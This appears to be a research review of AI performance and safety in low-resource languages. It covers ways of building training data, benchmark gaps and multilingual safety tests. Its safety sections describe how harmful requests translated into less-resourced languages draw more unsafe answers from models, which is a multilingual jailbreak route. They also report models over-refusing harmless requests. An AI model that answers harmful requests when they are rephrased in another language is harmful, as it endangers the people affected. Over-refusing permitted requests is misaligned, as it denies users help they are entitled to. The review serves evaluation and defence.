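Manoj and colleagues' evidence that the generated text improves a model is weak. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text, then continued training on either the same text again or generated text. The model scored slightly higher with generated text on five of six tests, but nearly every score was close to chance. In another experiment, they finished training an existing model on either web text or generated text. With generated text, the model scored slightly higher on sentiment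 (63.1% against 61.7%) but clearly lower on recognising paraphrases (73.6% against 78.2%).

Zamir and colleagues got larger gains by combining methods. They mixed equal parts of native text, translated text and English, had a large model rewrite all of it, and continued training Google's Gemma 3 on the result. For Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, a mixture of only 433 million tokens raised the 4-billion-parameter version's average score from 40 to 52, slightly above the 12-billion-parameter version without this added training. A similar mixture for Māori raised the score from 36 to 48.

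Most of these tests were machine-translated, which may inflate the scores of a model trained on machine-translated text. The Chichewa model gained 18 points on machine-translated science questions but only 4.5 on professionally translated exam questions.

Zamir and colleagues could do this for Chichewa because a good translation system already existed. They tested systems by translating English sentences into Chichewa and back, then comparing the result with the original. Microsoft's commercial system scored 45 on BLEU, while Gemma 3 scored 11 and Llama 3.1 scored 3. A developer who relied on Gemma or Llama to write Chichewa would have put many errors into the training set.

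### Scanned books and transcribed speech

Some languages have much more text in print than online. To use it, developers photograph each page and convert the image to text with optical character recognition software. The software has to handle the language's script and old typefaces, and someone should check a sample for errors. According to Massey University's *AI speaks English*, a team led by Surangika Ranathunga is using this method for languages whose printed material nobody has digitised.

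Scanning a thousand books of 80,000 words each would yield about 80 million words, nearly as much as all the Māori text in HPLT 2.0. That is a realistic target for a language with a long publishing history, but a language that people mainly speak may not have a thousand books to scan.

Speech is a possible source of text for those languages. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, so a project with 10,000 hours of recordings could produce 90 million words. If each hour takes five hours to transcribe, the project would need 50,000 hours of work, or about 28 people working for a year. Speech recognition software can do most of the transcription once it works well in the language, but it must first be trained on transcribed recordings.

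How much such a project improves a model depends on how much text the language already has. Under the scaling law fitted to C4, doubling the supply of text cuts the part of the loss due to limited text by about 22%. Ninety million words would roughly double the supply of Māori text and increase the supply of Swahili text by about a sixth.

### Paid and community collection

Asking people to write new text is the slowest method. Someone who writes 500 words an hour would need 200,000 hours to produce 100 million words. It therefore makes more sense for material that is useful in small amounts, such as translated sentence pairs. After three years' work, Ranathunga's team is about to release more than 100,000 sentences, each in Sinhala, Tamil and English. At 20 words a sentence, that is only about 2 million words per language. But developers can use the sentences to train or improve a translation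 system, which can then produce far more text than the team could write.

The largest recent collection effort is a joint commitment announced in September 2026. According to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the partners want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in today's models to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. Over the next year, they plan to build shared open data, create tests to track progress, turn the data into working tools, and develop practices to protect privacy, consent and communities' control over their data.

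The foundation lists about 60 partners, including:

- Technology companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia, along with the OpenAI Foundation.
- African organisations: Masakhane, Lelapa, Data Science Nigeria and Digital Umuganda.
- Indian organisations: AI4Bharat, Bhashini, Karya and Sarvam AI.
- Public bodies: the World Bank Group, UNICEF, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, and a ministry in Senegal.

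The commitment includes no budget and no target for the amount of text, so it is hard to say how far it will reduce the shortage. Its promise of open data and shared tests may matter more than how much text it adds, since the companies that build the largest models have agreed to take part.

### When machine output becomes training text

Errors in translated and generated text can spread into later training data. Someone posts a poor translation on a website or in a small Wikipedia edition, a crawler collects it, and developers use it to train the next translation system. That system learns the errors and repeats them in new text. Large languages have enough native writing to dilute the errors, but small ones may not.

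Kunz cites a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues that found a high share of web text is machine-translated, especially in lower-resource languages. However, the speakers who checked Yoruba text in HPLT 3.0 found little obvious machine translation.

A weak Wikipedia edition can also damage the tools that developers rely on. Text copied from English into the Dagbani edition damaged FineWeb2's list of common Dagbani words. That text was not machine-translated, but bad Dagbani that looked fluent would have been harder to notice.

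A loop can also form within a single project. Manoj and colleagues checked the fluency of their generated text with a small language model that they had trained partly on generated text. Such a filter may rate text as fluent because it contains patterns typical of the generators' output.

Machine translation also tends to narrow vocabulary. In 100 MB samples, Kunz counted 836,000 distinct words in native English and between 351,000 and 611,000 in the translated versions. If each new system learns from the output of the last, rare words could gradually disappear. Idahl and colleagues warn that their collection could contribute to this, since future translation systems may train on it. They label the text as synthetic, but the label is lost when someone copies a paragraph onto a website.

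### Local knowledge and everyday usage

A translated page still describes the original writer's world. Ranathunga describes a mathematics problem, written by a model, in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with a gift of Ceylon tea, which comes from Sri Lanka. The arithmetic was correct and the Sinhala could have been too, but no Sri Lankan teacher would have written the problem.

Idahl and colleagues tested for this gap in Norwegian, with models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. Models trained on native text were better than those trained on translations at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and stayed ahead throughout training. This held in both written standards of Norwegian. The models trained on translations eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and science. Translation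 thus seems to be a good source of general knowledge but a poor one of local knowledge.

Ordinary ways of speaking are also missing. The English pages that Idahl and colleagues selected favour factual, formal prose over dialect and conversation, and translation can't add what the source lacks. Rephrasing may remove more. Rewriting shortened the German text in *From Data to Device*, probably by dropping colloquial and repetitive passages. Zamir and colleagues also removed toxic and harmful material as they rewrote their text, so their models had fewer chances to learn how people insult or threaten each other in Chichewa. Transcribed conversation could fill some of these gaps as well as add to the amount of text.

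This matters for safety because harmful language is often informal and local. Velasco and Roque trained their Indonesian models on the same labelled examples and tested how well they recognised toxic messages. Among the largest models, one with no pretraining scored 41.0, one pretrained on translations 45.2, and one pretrained on native text 54.7. Translated text provided less than a third of the benefit of native text, although it had done as well or nearly as well on sentiment and logical inference. Adding a billion native tokens to the translated text raised the score only to 48.3. Velasco and Roque recommend that developers with a fixed budget translate examples for tasks such as sentiment analysis and pay native annotators for tasks such as toxicity detection.

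## Do models perform worse in languages with less text?

Most of the experiments described so far used small research models. Today's leading commercial models are far larger and were trained on much more text in other languages, so a shortage in any one language might matter less. They still do worse in languages with little text, but the gap on the tests that developers report most often is much smaller than it was two years ago.

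### Scores in English and other languages

Many developers test models with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The questions were originally in English, but developers can translate them to compare a model's scores across languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, part of its Claude documentation, gives each model's scores in 15 languages as a percentage of its English score. The table compares the current figures with those for two older models in a previous version of the documentation. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest tier, Sonnet is in the middle, and Fable is the most capable.

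| Language | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 96.9% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 98.5% | 80.1% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 96.9% | 64.7% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 93.6% | 46.1% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

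The Yoruba gap fell from 35 points to 6 for Sonnet and from 54 to 13 for Haiku, but the older and current models weren't tested in quite the same way. The older models answered questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, while the current ones answered Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages. The current models also used the highest reasoning setting. These differences probably don't account for the whole improvement.

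Percentages of the English score can make a gap look smaller than it is. An older page from Anthropic gives raw scores, and Haiku 3.5 answered 81.5% of questions correctly in English and 37.6% in Yoruba. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. Counting only what the model achieved above guessing, its Yoruba performance was

$$\frac{37.6 - 25}{81.5 - 25} \approx 22\%$$

of its English performance, not 46%. High scores can hide a difference too. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the English questions correctly, a figure chosen for illustration, it would get 78% right in Yoruba. A Yoruba speaker would then receive a wrong answer more than twice as often as an English speaker.

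An average over many languages can hide poor performance in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU across all 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa. If one language scored 20 points below the rest, that average would fall by only about half a point. The *System Card* also notes that output quality varies by language.

Some tests cover many more languages. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark of 16 language tasks in 517 African languages. Models performed markedly worse in most of these languages than in English, including widely spoken ones such as Hausa and Oromo. SAHARA's creators attribute the gap to decades of underinvestment rather than any difficulty in the languages themselves. Their results predate the current models in the table.

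### Testing the link with web text

The World Bank's August 2026 analysis plots the number of people who speak each language against the number of web addresses in it. This shows how unevenly the web covers languages, but the analysis contains no model scores, so it can't show whether models do worse where there is less text. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models are less useful in the languages of poorer countries, but they rely on earlier research rather than new tests.

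English's share of web addresses may also understate its advantage in academic subjects. According to the World Bank, 19% of people speak English, but nearly 98% of scientific papers are in English, more than twice its share of web addresses.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), researchers at the language-services company RWS, tested the link directly in *M-GATE*. They gave 53 models from 13 developers the same English sentences, and each model translated every sentence into 29 languages and then back into English. Three small language models compared the results with the originals and scored how much of the meaning had survived from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judges needed to know only English, not languages such as Fijian. On a sample of 300 sentences, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators.

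The main results use the hardest 50 of 100 sentences. Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, while Fijian scored 0.29, Quechua 0.30 and Guarani 0.31. Fijian's score is about 2.2 on the original scale, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning was missing or wrong. A language's score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, so differences in web share statistically account for about three quarters of the variation between languages.

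German makes up about 6% of Common Crawl and Fijian 0.0001%. These two languages alone give a rough slope:

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.29}{\log_{10}(5.98 / 0.0001)} \approx 0.12$$

A tenfold increase in web share is associated with a score about 0.12 higher, and a doubling with a score only about 0.04 higher. If the relationship is causal, a developer would have to add a great deal of text to raise a language's score substantially.

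People outside the companies cannot easily test whether having less text causes worse performance. Common Crawl's language shares are only a proxy for the models' training data, and *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the mix of languages in its training data. That study found differences between two of the companies' models in Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin, but could not tell whether training text or model design caused them. Open models with documented training text would allow a better test.

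### Other explanations for the gap

Many languages with little text are also unrelated to any large language, and could score badly for that reason. To check this, Burkert and colleagues repeated their analysis on just the ten Indo-European languages, from German to Assamese, and the correlation was still 0.86. Among the remaining languages it was 0.84. Relatedness may help individual languages, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

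The effect of script is harder to separate from the effect of having little text. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark of 12 Southeast Asian languages, the lowest scores in question answering and summarization were in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which all have their own scripts and little text. But Google's open model Gemma 3 also did badly in Ilocano, a Philippine language written in Latin letters, so an unfamiliar script can't be the only cause.

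Scripts also affect how a tokenizer splits text. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's tokenizer used 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, and that some others used 10 to 13 times as many for the languages that needed the most tokens. It is less clear whether this reduces understanding. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) measured how much worse models do when the evidence they need is in another language. The loss tended to be larger for languages whose words were split more heavily (correlation 0.455), but with so few languages this could be chance (p = 0.077).

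The same study found that the loss tended to be larger for languages in lower classes of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. Losses also varied within a class, and were much larger in Xhosa than in Swahili, though both are in class 2. According to the study, the overall pattern does not establish cause and effect, because low-resource languages may also have lower-quality training text and fewer kinds of writing.

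Money and institutions matter as well. Maltese scored 0.74 in Burkert and colleagues' test despite having one of the smallest web shares. They suggest that its status as an official EU language has brought it carefully translated text and sustained investment. The leading companies also do dedicated training and evaluation in Korean and Arabic, although both have smaller web shares than Czech. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a test of multi-turn tasks in 30 languages, calculates how closely each model's scores follow the languages' economic weight. Because rich countries' languages usually have more text, a correlation between scores and text may partly reflect wealth.

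The test material can also affect the ranking. *Nsanku* (2026) measured how well 19 models translate 43 Ghanaian languages by comparing their output with published Bible translations. Siwu has relatively few speakers but came first, with an average score of 25.7. Twi, one of Ghana's best-documented languages, averaged 21.8, and Nkonya came last with 11.7. The study attributes surprising results like Siwu's partly to the quality and completeness of the Bible translations. Models may also have seen some of these translations in training, since the Bible makes up much of the web text in many small languages.

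### Which abilities carry over?

Models can still do well at mathematics in languages with less text. In *DeepSEA*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics and above 83% in science in all 12 languages. A model that understands a mathematics question can use the same methods in Lao as in English, and the answer may be only a number. But the model must still understand the question, and Gemma 3's mathematics score fell to 68.8% in Ilocano.

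Writing ability carries over less well to these languages. Gemma 3 scored only 9.2 for translation in Ilocano. Its summaries in Burmese scored 22.1 on a measure of overlap in short strings of characters with a reference summary. Both scores were sharp drops from the model's results in larger languages, though they can't be compared directly with the mathematics score because the scales differ.

A model can also write fluently without knowing a language's rules well. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences that depended on grammar absent from English, then kept the ones that models found hardest. When asked whether each sentence was correct, the best two models reached 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the median was about 0. Models from the same group scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors, so the weakness lies in subtle points of grammar. It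 also appears in larger languages. Nearly all the models were at or below chance in Japanese and Polish as well as in Khmer and Fijian, though the sentences differ between languages and the researchers advise against ranking languages by these scores.

Models' knowledge of local facts and idioms depends more on native text, as Idahl and colleagues found in Norwegian. Recent models preserved idioms almost perfectly in the round-trip test, but this is little evidence that they know local idioms, because the test used English idioms and a plain paraphrase of the meaning could earn full marks.

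The largest models may have learned a good deal of local knowledge anyway. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU, which has culturally grounded questions in ten Indian languages and English, according to the model's system card. It scored about the same on Global-MMLU (94.0%), although the two tests have different questions. But MILU's Indian languages are hardly typical of low-resource languages. Anthropic says it spent six months curating better training data in ten widely spoken languages of India, nine of which are in MILU, and that its models improved as a result.

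### Errors in translated tests

A mistranslated question can cost a model marks that it would have earned with a correct translation. Suppose that a share $e$ of the translated questions are so garbled that the model can only guess. If its true score is $S$ and guessing scores $g$, its measured score is

$$S_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)\,S + e\,g$$

If a model's true score is 90%, each question has four options and 5% of questions are garbled, the measured score is 86.75%, or about 96% of the true score. A model that was equally good in both languages would appear to have a gap of nearly 4%, which is larger than the gap reported for Sonnet 5.5 in Swahili. For the strongest models, bad translations could produce much or all of the remaining difference.

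Anthropic gives no audited error rate for the Global-MMLU translations, but its scores allow a rough upper limit. Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% of its English result in Yoruba. If it answered 90% correctly in English, it lost about 1.35 percentage points in Yoruba. Each garbled question costs 65 points on average (90 minus 25), so even if garbling caused the entire loss,

$$e = \frac{1.35}{65} \approx 2\%$$

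If Haiku 5.5 also scored 90% in English, garbling 2% of the questions would lower its Yoruba score by only about 1.4%, far less than its actual gap of 13%. Most of Haiku's gap is therefore probably real. Fable's gap is too small to interpret, because the company excluded up to 1.7% of questions from each score when the model did not answer them or a safety filter blocked them.

This limit covers only errors that mislead Fable. A strong model might work out what a badly translated question meant, or recognise the English original, which has been public for years. Burkert and colleagues keep their own test sentences private because published questions tend to end up in training data.

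Poor translation can also raise scores. Text that closely follows English wording may be easier for a model than natural writing. This may be why Zamir and colleagues' Chichewa model gained more on machine-translated questions than on professionally translated ones. The older test used professional translators for all its languages. Anthropic says this gives more confidence in the results for languages like Yoruba, but it doesn't report an error rate for that test either. Fluent speakers could measure the error rate by comparing a random sample of questions with the originals and recording which errors change the right answer.

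### Is scale closing the gap?

The strongest evidence that scale is closing the gap comes from comparing models tested on the same material. Among the current Claude models, the Yoruba score rises from 87.0% for Haiku to 93.6% for Sonnet, 96.3% for Opus and 98.5% for Fable. There is no reason to think the larger models had access to much more Yoruba text, although Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts.

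The round-trip test supports the same conclusion and includes much smaller languages. Burkert and colleagues compared models released between May 2024 and June 2026, using each model's best setting. Average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the ten lowest-resource languages, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource languages. High scores have less room to rise, which explains part of this difference but not the 0.18 gain in the lowest-resource languages. By the slope calculated above, that gain is about as large as the score difference between two languages whose web shares differ thirtyfold.

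Translations can improve without new training text. Turning on a model's reasoning mode improved its translations in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average, which is slightly more than the difference associated with doubling a language's share of the web.

The gap may appear to be closing only because of which languages get tested. Yoruba is the lowest-scoring language in Anthropic's table, but it has tens of millions of speakers and appears in most multilingual benchmarks. A developer who wants better published scores therefore has a reason to collect text in Yoruba but not in Nkonya. Even Burkert and colleagues, who set out to include small languages, accepted only those with a settled written standard. They excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems, and acknowledge that their criteria favour languages with institutional support.

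Olofsson adds that high scores are weak evidence that a model is useful in practice. A model that can translate a sentence into Yoruba may still be unreliable for public health advice or help with an insurance claim. In her view, training a model on a language does not mean it works for the people who speak it, and those people should help decide what counts as working.

The improvement for the languages in the table is too large and consistent to dismiss as an effect of test selection, but it doesn't show that models have also improved in the thousands of languages without tests. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource part of the round-trip test, still below the high-resource average of 0.85. The low-resource part includes Tagalog, which has about 80 million speakers, as well as Fijian.

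The difference matters for the smallest languages, where Zamir and colleagues recommend translating requests into English. If the translation loses part of the meaning, a model that reasons well in English will answer a question the user didn't ask. Schlaepfer writes that translation cannot fully close the gap. In the round-trip test, the models most often lost implied meanings and the link between an action and the person who did it. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" could come back as "the concerns were dismissed".

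## Are models less safe in languages with less text?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers sent models the same harmful requests in different languages and found that the models refused less often in languages with less text. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some models give many more unsafe answers outside English, others give fewer, and a few give almost none in any language.

### The early studies

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a test called MultiJail from 315 harmful requests in English and human translations into nine other languages. Three of the nine were high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and had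 GPT-4 mark each one as safe, unsafe or invalid. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, cite this work as evidence that safeguards were weaker outside English, particularly in the low-resource group. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, tested four widely used models on the XSafety benchmark and found that they gave unsafe answers more often in every other language than in English.

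Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sent GPT-4 harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, using machine translation for both the requests and the answers. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into three groups. An answer was harmful if it went along with the request, harmless if it recognised the bad intent and refused, and irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the instruction. They calculated two rates from these counts:

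$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

The harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that are harmful. Multiplying it by the share of requests that get a relevant answer gives the usual unsafe-answer rate, which is harmful answers as a share of all requests.

| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful, of all requests |
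|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Igbo | 38% | 72% | 27% |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% | 27% |
| Hausa | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% | 19% |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% | 18% |
| Low-resource average | 30% | 74% | 22% |

The gap between the two groups was very large, but within the low-resource group, the rate of harmful answers did not depend on how much text a language had. Urdu has far more text than Kamba, a language of Kenya, yet their rates were almost the same. GPT-4 misunderstood Kamba most often, so fewer of its answers to Kamba prompts could do harm.

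Shen and colleagues report a harmful rate of 35% for low-resource languages in their text, but the languages in their table average 30%. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues still use the higher figure in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, writing in the present tense that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages like Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. The 35% matches a result for GPT-4 as it stood by January 2024, and the table containing that result does not include English.

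Shen and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without safety training. Before safety training, the rate of harmful responses was 77% in high-resource languages and 80% in low-resource ones. In Meta's safety-trained version, the rates were about 35% and 57%. Safety training therefore widened the gap from 3 percentage points to about 22. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining.

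### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

The widest recent test is MSafeTemp, from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). It starts from English requests in two public AI safety datasets, 200 from HarmBench and 500 from WildGuardMix. Language models turned each request into many versions, in 60 languages for HarmBench and 44 for WildGuardMix. Some versions are translations that keep the harmful content generic, and others are localized to refer to real groups, institutions or events that speakers of the language would know. MSafeTemp also includes harmless requests with nearly the same wording, to measure over-refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer and the share of harmless HarmBench-style requests that the model refused.

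| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | Harmless requests refused | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
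| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English requests but gave them to 13.7% of the translated ones. If its true English rate were above about 1.5%, 200 safe answers in a row would be unlikely, so chance can't explain the difference. Someone who tested only in English would have rated Olmo among the safest models in the table. Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% after translation. Gemma became safer after translation on one test and less safe on the other, so a result from a single test may not hold in general.

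Two things besides language could have widened Olmo's gap. HarmBench is public, and developers may have trained their models to refuse requests worded like its English originals. The translated figures also average over paraphrases with different details filled in, while the English figures come from the original requests alone. On WildGuardMix, paraphrases raised unsafe-answer rates by up to 3.7 percentage points over the main version of each request, but on HarmBench they did not.

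Qwen and GPT-OSS stayed below 1% throughout, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the requests labeled harmless on HarmBench and 45.1% on WildGuardMix. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. When people fluent in 11 of the languages checked a sample of the labels, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" ones but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Neuwinger and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate over-refusal.

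The averages compare English with other languages in general, so they can't show whether unsafe answers increase as text gets scarcer. Olmo and the first two Apertus models did worse in nearly every other language than in English, which suggests that a shortage of text is not the only cause. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model gave more unsafe answers to translated requests than the 8-billion-parameter one, whereas the larger Claude models had smaller gaps between English and other languages on knowledge questions.

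Localized requests drew fewer unsafe answers from most of the models than translated ones did, even though English safety data rarely mentions a local militia or a regional slur. But the two kinds of request exposed different weaknesses. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the details, the models failed about equally often on the generic and local versions. Only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that appeared with either version appeared with both. A developer who fixed every failure in the translated versions would still miss many in the localized ones.

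### Separating the model, the language and the request

A high unsafe-answer rate in Swahili could mean that the model is unsafe in every language, that the requests are hard to answer safely in any language, that Swahili makes requests harder to answer safely in general, or that it does so for a few particular requests. Zhang and colleagues estimate these effects separately with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. They treat models as the students and safe answers as correct ones.

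For model $j$, request $i$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe answer is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The formula has four main quantities:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, whatever the language.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
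- $\gamma_L$ is how much harder the language makes every request, for every model.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is how much harder this request is in this language than the other quantities predict.

The term $\delta_{jL}$ allows a model to be unusually safe or unsafe in one language, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for requests that more clearly separate safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\tau$ are zero for English.

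Suppose a model has $\theta = 1.5$, a request has $\beta = -1$, and $\alpha = 1$. In English, the probability of a safe answer is $\sigma(2.5)$, or 92%. Suppose Swahili adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every request. If this request has no further difficulty specific to Swahili ($\tau = 0$), the probability is $\sigma(2.2)$, or 90%. If $\tau = 0.7$, the probability drops to $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. An evaluator could not tell from the average over many requests whether all of them had become slightly harder or a few had become much harder.

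Estimating $\gamma$ and $\tau$ together is difficult because raising $\gamma$ and lowering every $\tau$ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and held their $\tau$ values close to zero. For the other requests, they used a statistical assumption that keeps $\tau$ small unless the data clearly support a larger value.

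They applied the method to MultiJail, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in 61 configurations, each combining one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

A single safety score per model makes sense only if models that refuse one kind of harm also tend to refuse others. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had set a threshold: the main pattern in the answers should be at least 3 times as strong as the next. MultiJail clearly met it with a ratio of 7.4, but a sample of XSafety met it only narrowly, at 3.3.

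Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, where it did best. GPT models more often showed the older pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

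The count of 22 makes the finding look broader than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran each model at four settings, so the 16 Grok configurations are probably four models and the DeepSeek ones a single model. DeepSeek also gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages. But the pattern appeared again on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations. Eight of these were from Grok, down from 16, and eight were from GPT, so which models do worse in English depends partly on the test.

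Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. They considered whether requests written in English work best in English, but think this is unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on a second test that used a different translation method. They suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

The results for individual requests fit the older view better. After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more often in requests about physical matters, such as theft and weapons, than in requests about abstract ones, such as discrimination. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. Testing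 each request only once would miss some of these failures.

The $\tau$ values improve the formula's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues held back a random fifth of the results and predicted them, the formula ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 94% of the time with $\tau$ and 89% of the time without it.

### When a model does not understand the request

Misunderstandings can raise or lower the measured rate. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in a low-resource language. In the low-resource language, translation errors make 10 of the requests harmless, and the model fails to understand another 30.

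| What happens | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands and refuses | 85 | 48 |
| The model understands and gives a harmful answer | 15 | 12 |
| The model writes garbled text | 0 | 30 |
| The model helps with a request that the translation made harmless | 0 | 10 |

The unsafe-answer rate in English is 15%. In the other language it depends on how the testers count:

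| Counting rule | Calculation | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text and harmless help both count as safe | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Garbled text is left out | 12 / 70 | 17% |
| Only requests that arrived intact and that the model understood count | 12 / 60 | 20% |
| Harmless help counts as unsafe, because the grader goes by the English original | 22 / 100 | 22% |
| Garbled text counts as unsafe | 42 / 100 | 42% |

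The model looks safer than in English under the first rule but is less safe under the third, which comes closest to measuring what safety training is supposed to achieve. As the model's command of the language improves, the 30 garbled answers will turn into refusals or harmful answers, and if the 20% rate holds, six of them will be harmful. A low rate of harmful answers that comes from poor understanding is therefore likely to rise as the model gets better.

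The published studies treat irrelevant and garbled answers differently. Shen and colleagues exclude irrelevant answers, as in the second row. Neuwinger and colleagues count only answers that go along with a harmful request, so garbled text lowers the rate they report, as in the first row. Their harmless requests don't fully solve this problem, because a garbled reply to a harmless request isn't a refusal either.

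Zhang and colleagues checked whether misunderstanding could explain Grok's better results outside English. They used GPT-4.1 mini to identify safe answers that actually reflected confusion, which made up 2.2%. After correcting for these, Grok's unsafe-answer rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any low-resource language. The reversal is therefore probably real for these models and languages. But Bengali, Swahili and Javanese all have far more text than most low-resource languages. The main grader was also least well tested in Swahili and Javanese, where the human evaluators relied on Google Translate. Native speakers checked its grades only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

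In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that misunderstanding was a much bigger problem in ten African languages, including Wolof, Twi and Oromo. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests because they knew the language too poorly, not because they refused. They do not count such answers as proper refusals. Their test also includes safe and unsafe requests about the same situation. If a model answers both with nonsense, its failure to help with the unsafe one is not evidence of safety training.

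Bad translations of the test itself seem to matter less on average, but can badly distort individual results. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found notable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, yet six of the 50 most extreme cases were severe mistranslations. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", so a model that explained how to warm up a car could have been marked unsafe. The English originals have faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one, also pointed out by the speakers, that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

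### Harm without a harmful request

A model can also harm someone who asks an innocent question. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models had the most difficulty with common-sense safety, where the model has to recognise that following a text would cause physical harm even though nothing in it is openly violent. Refusal rates don't measure this kind of failure, because refusing to answer an innocent question, such as one about a fever, would also be a failure.

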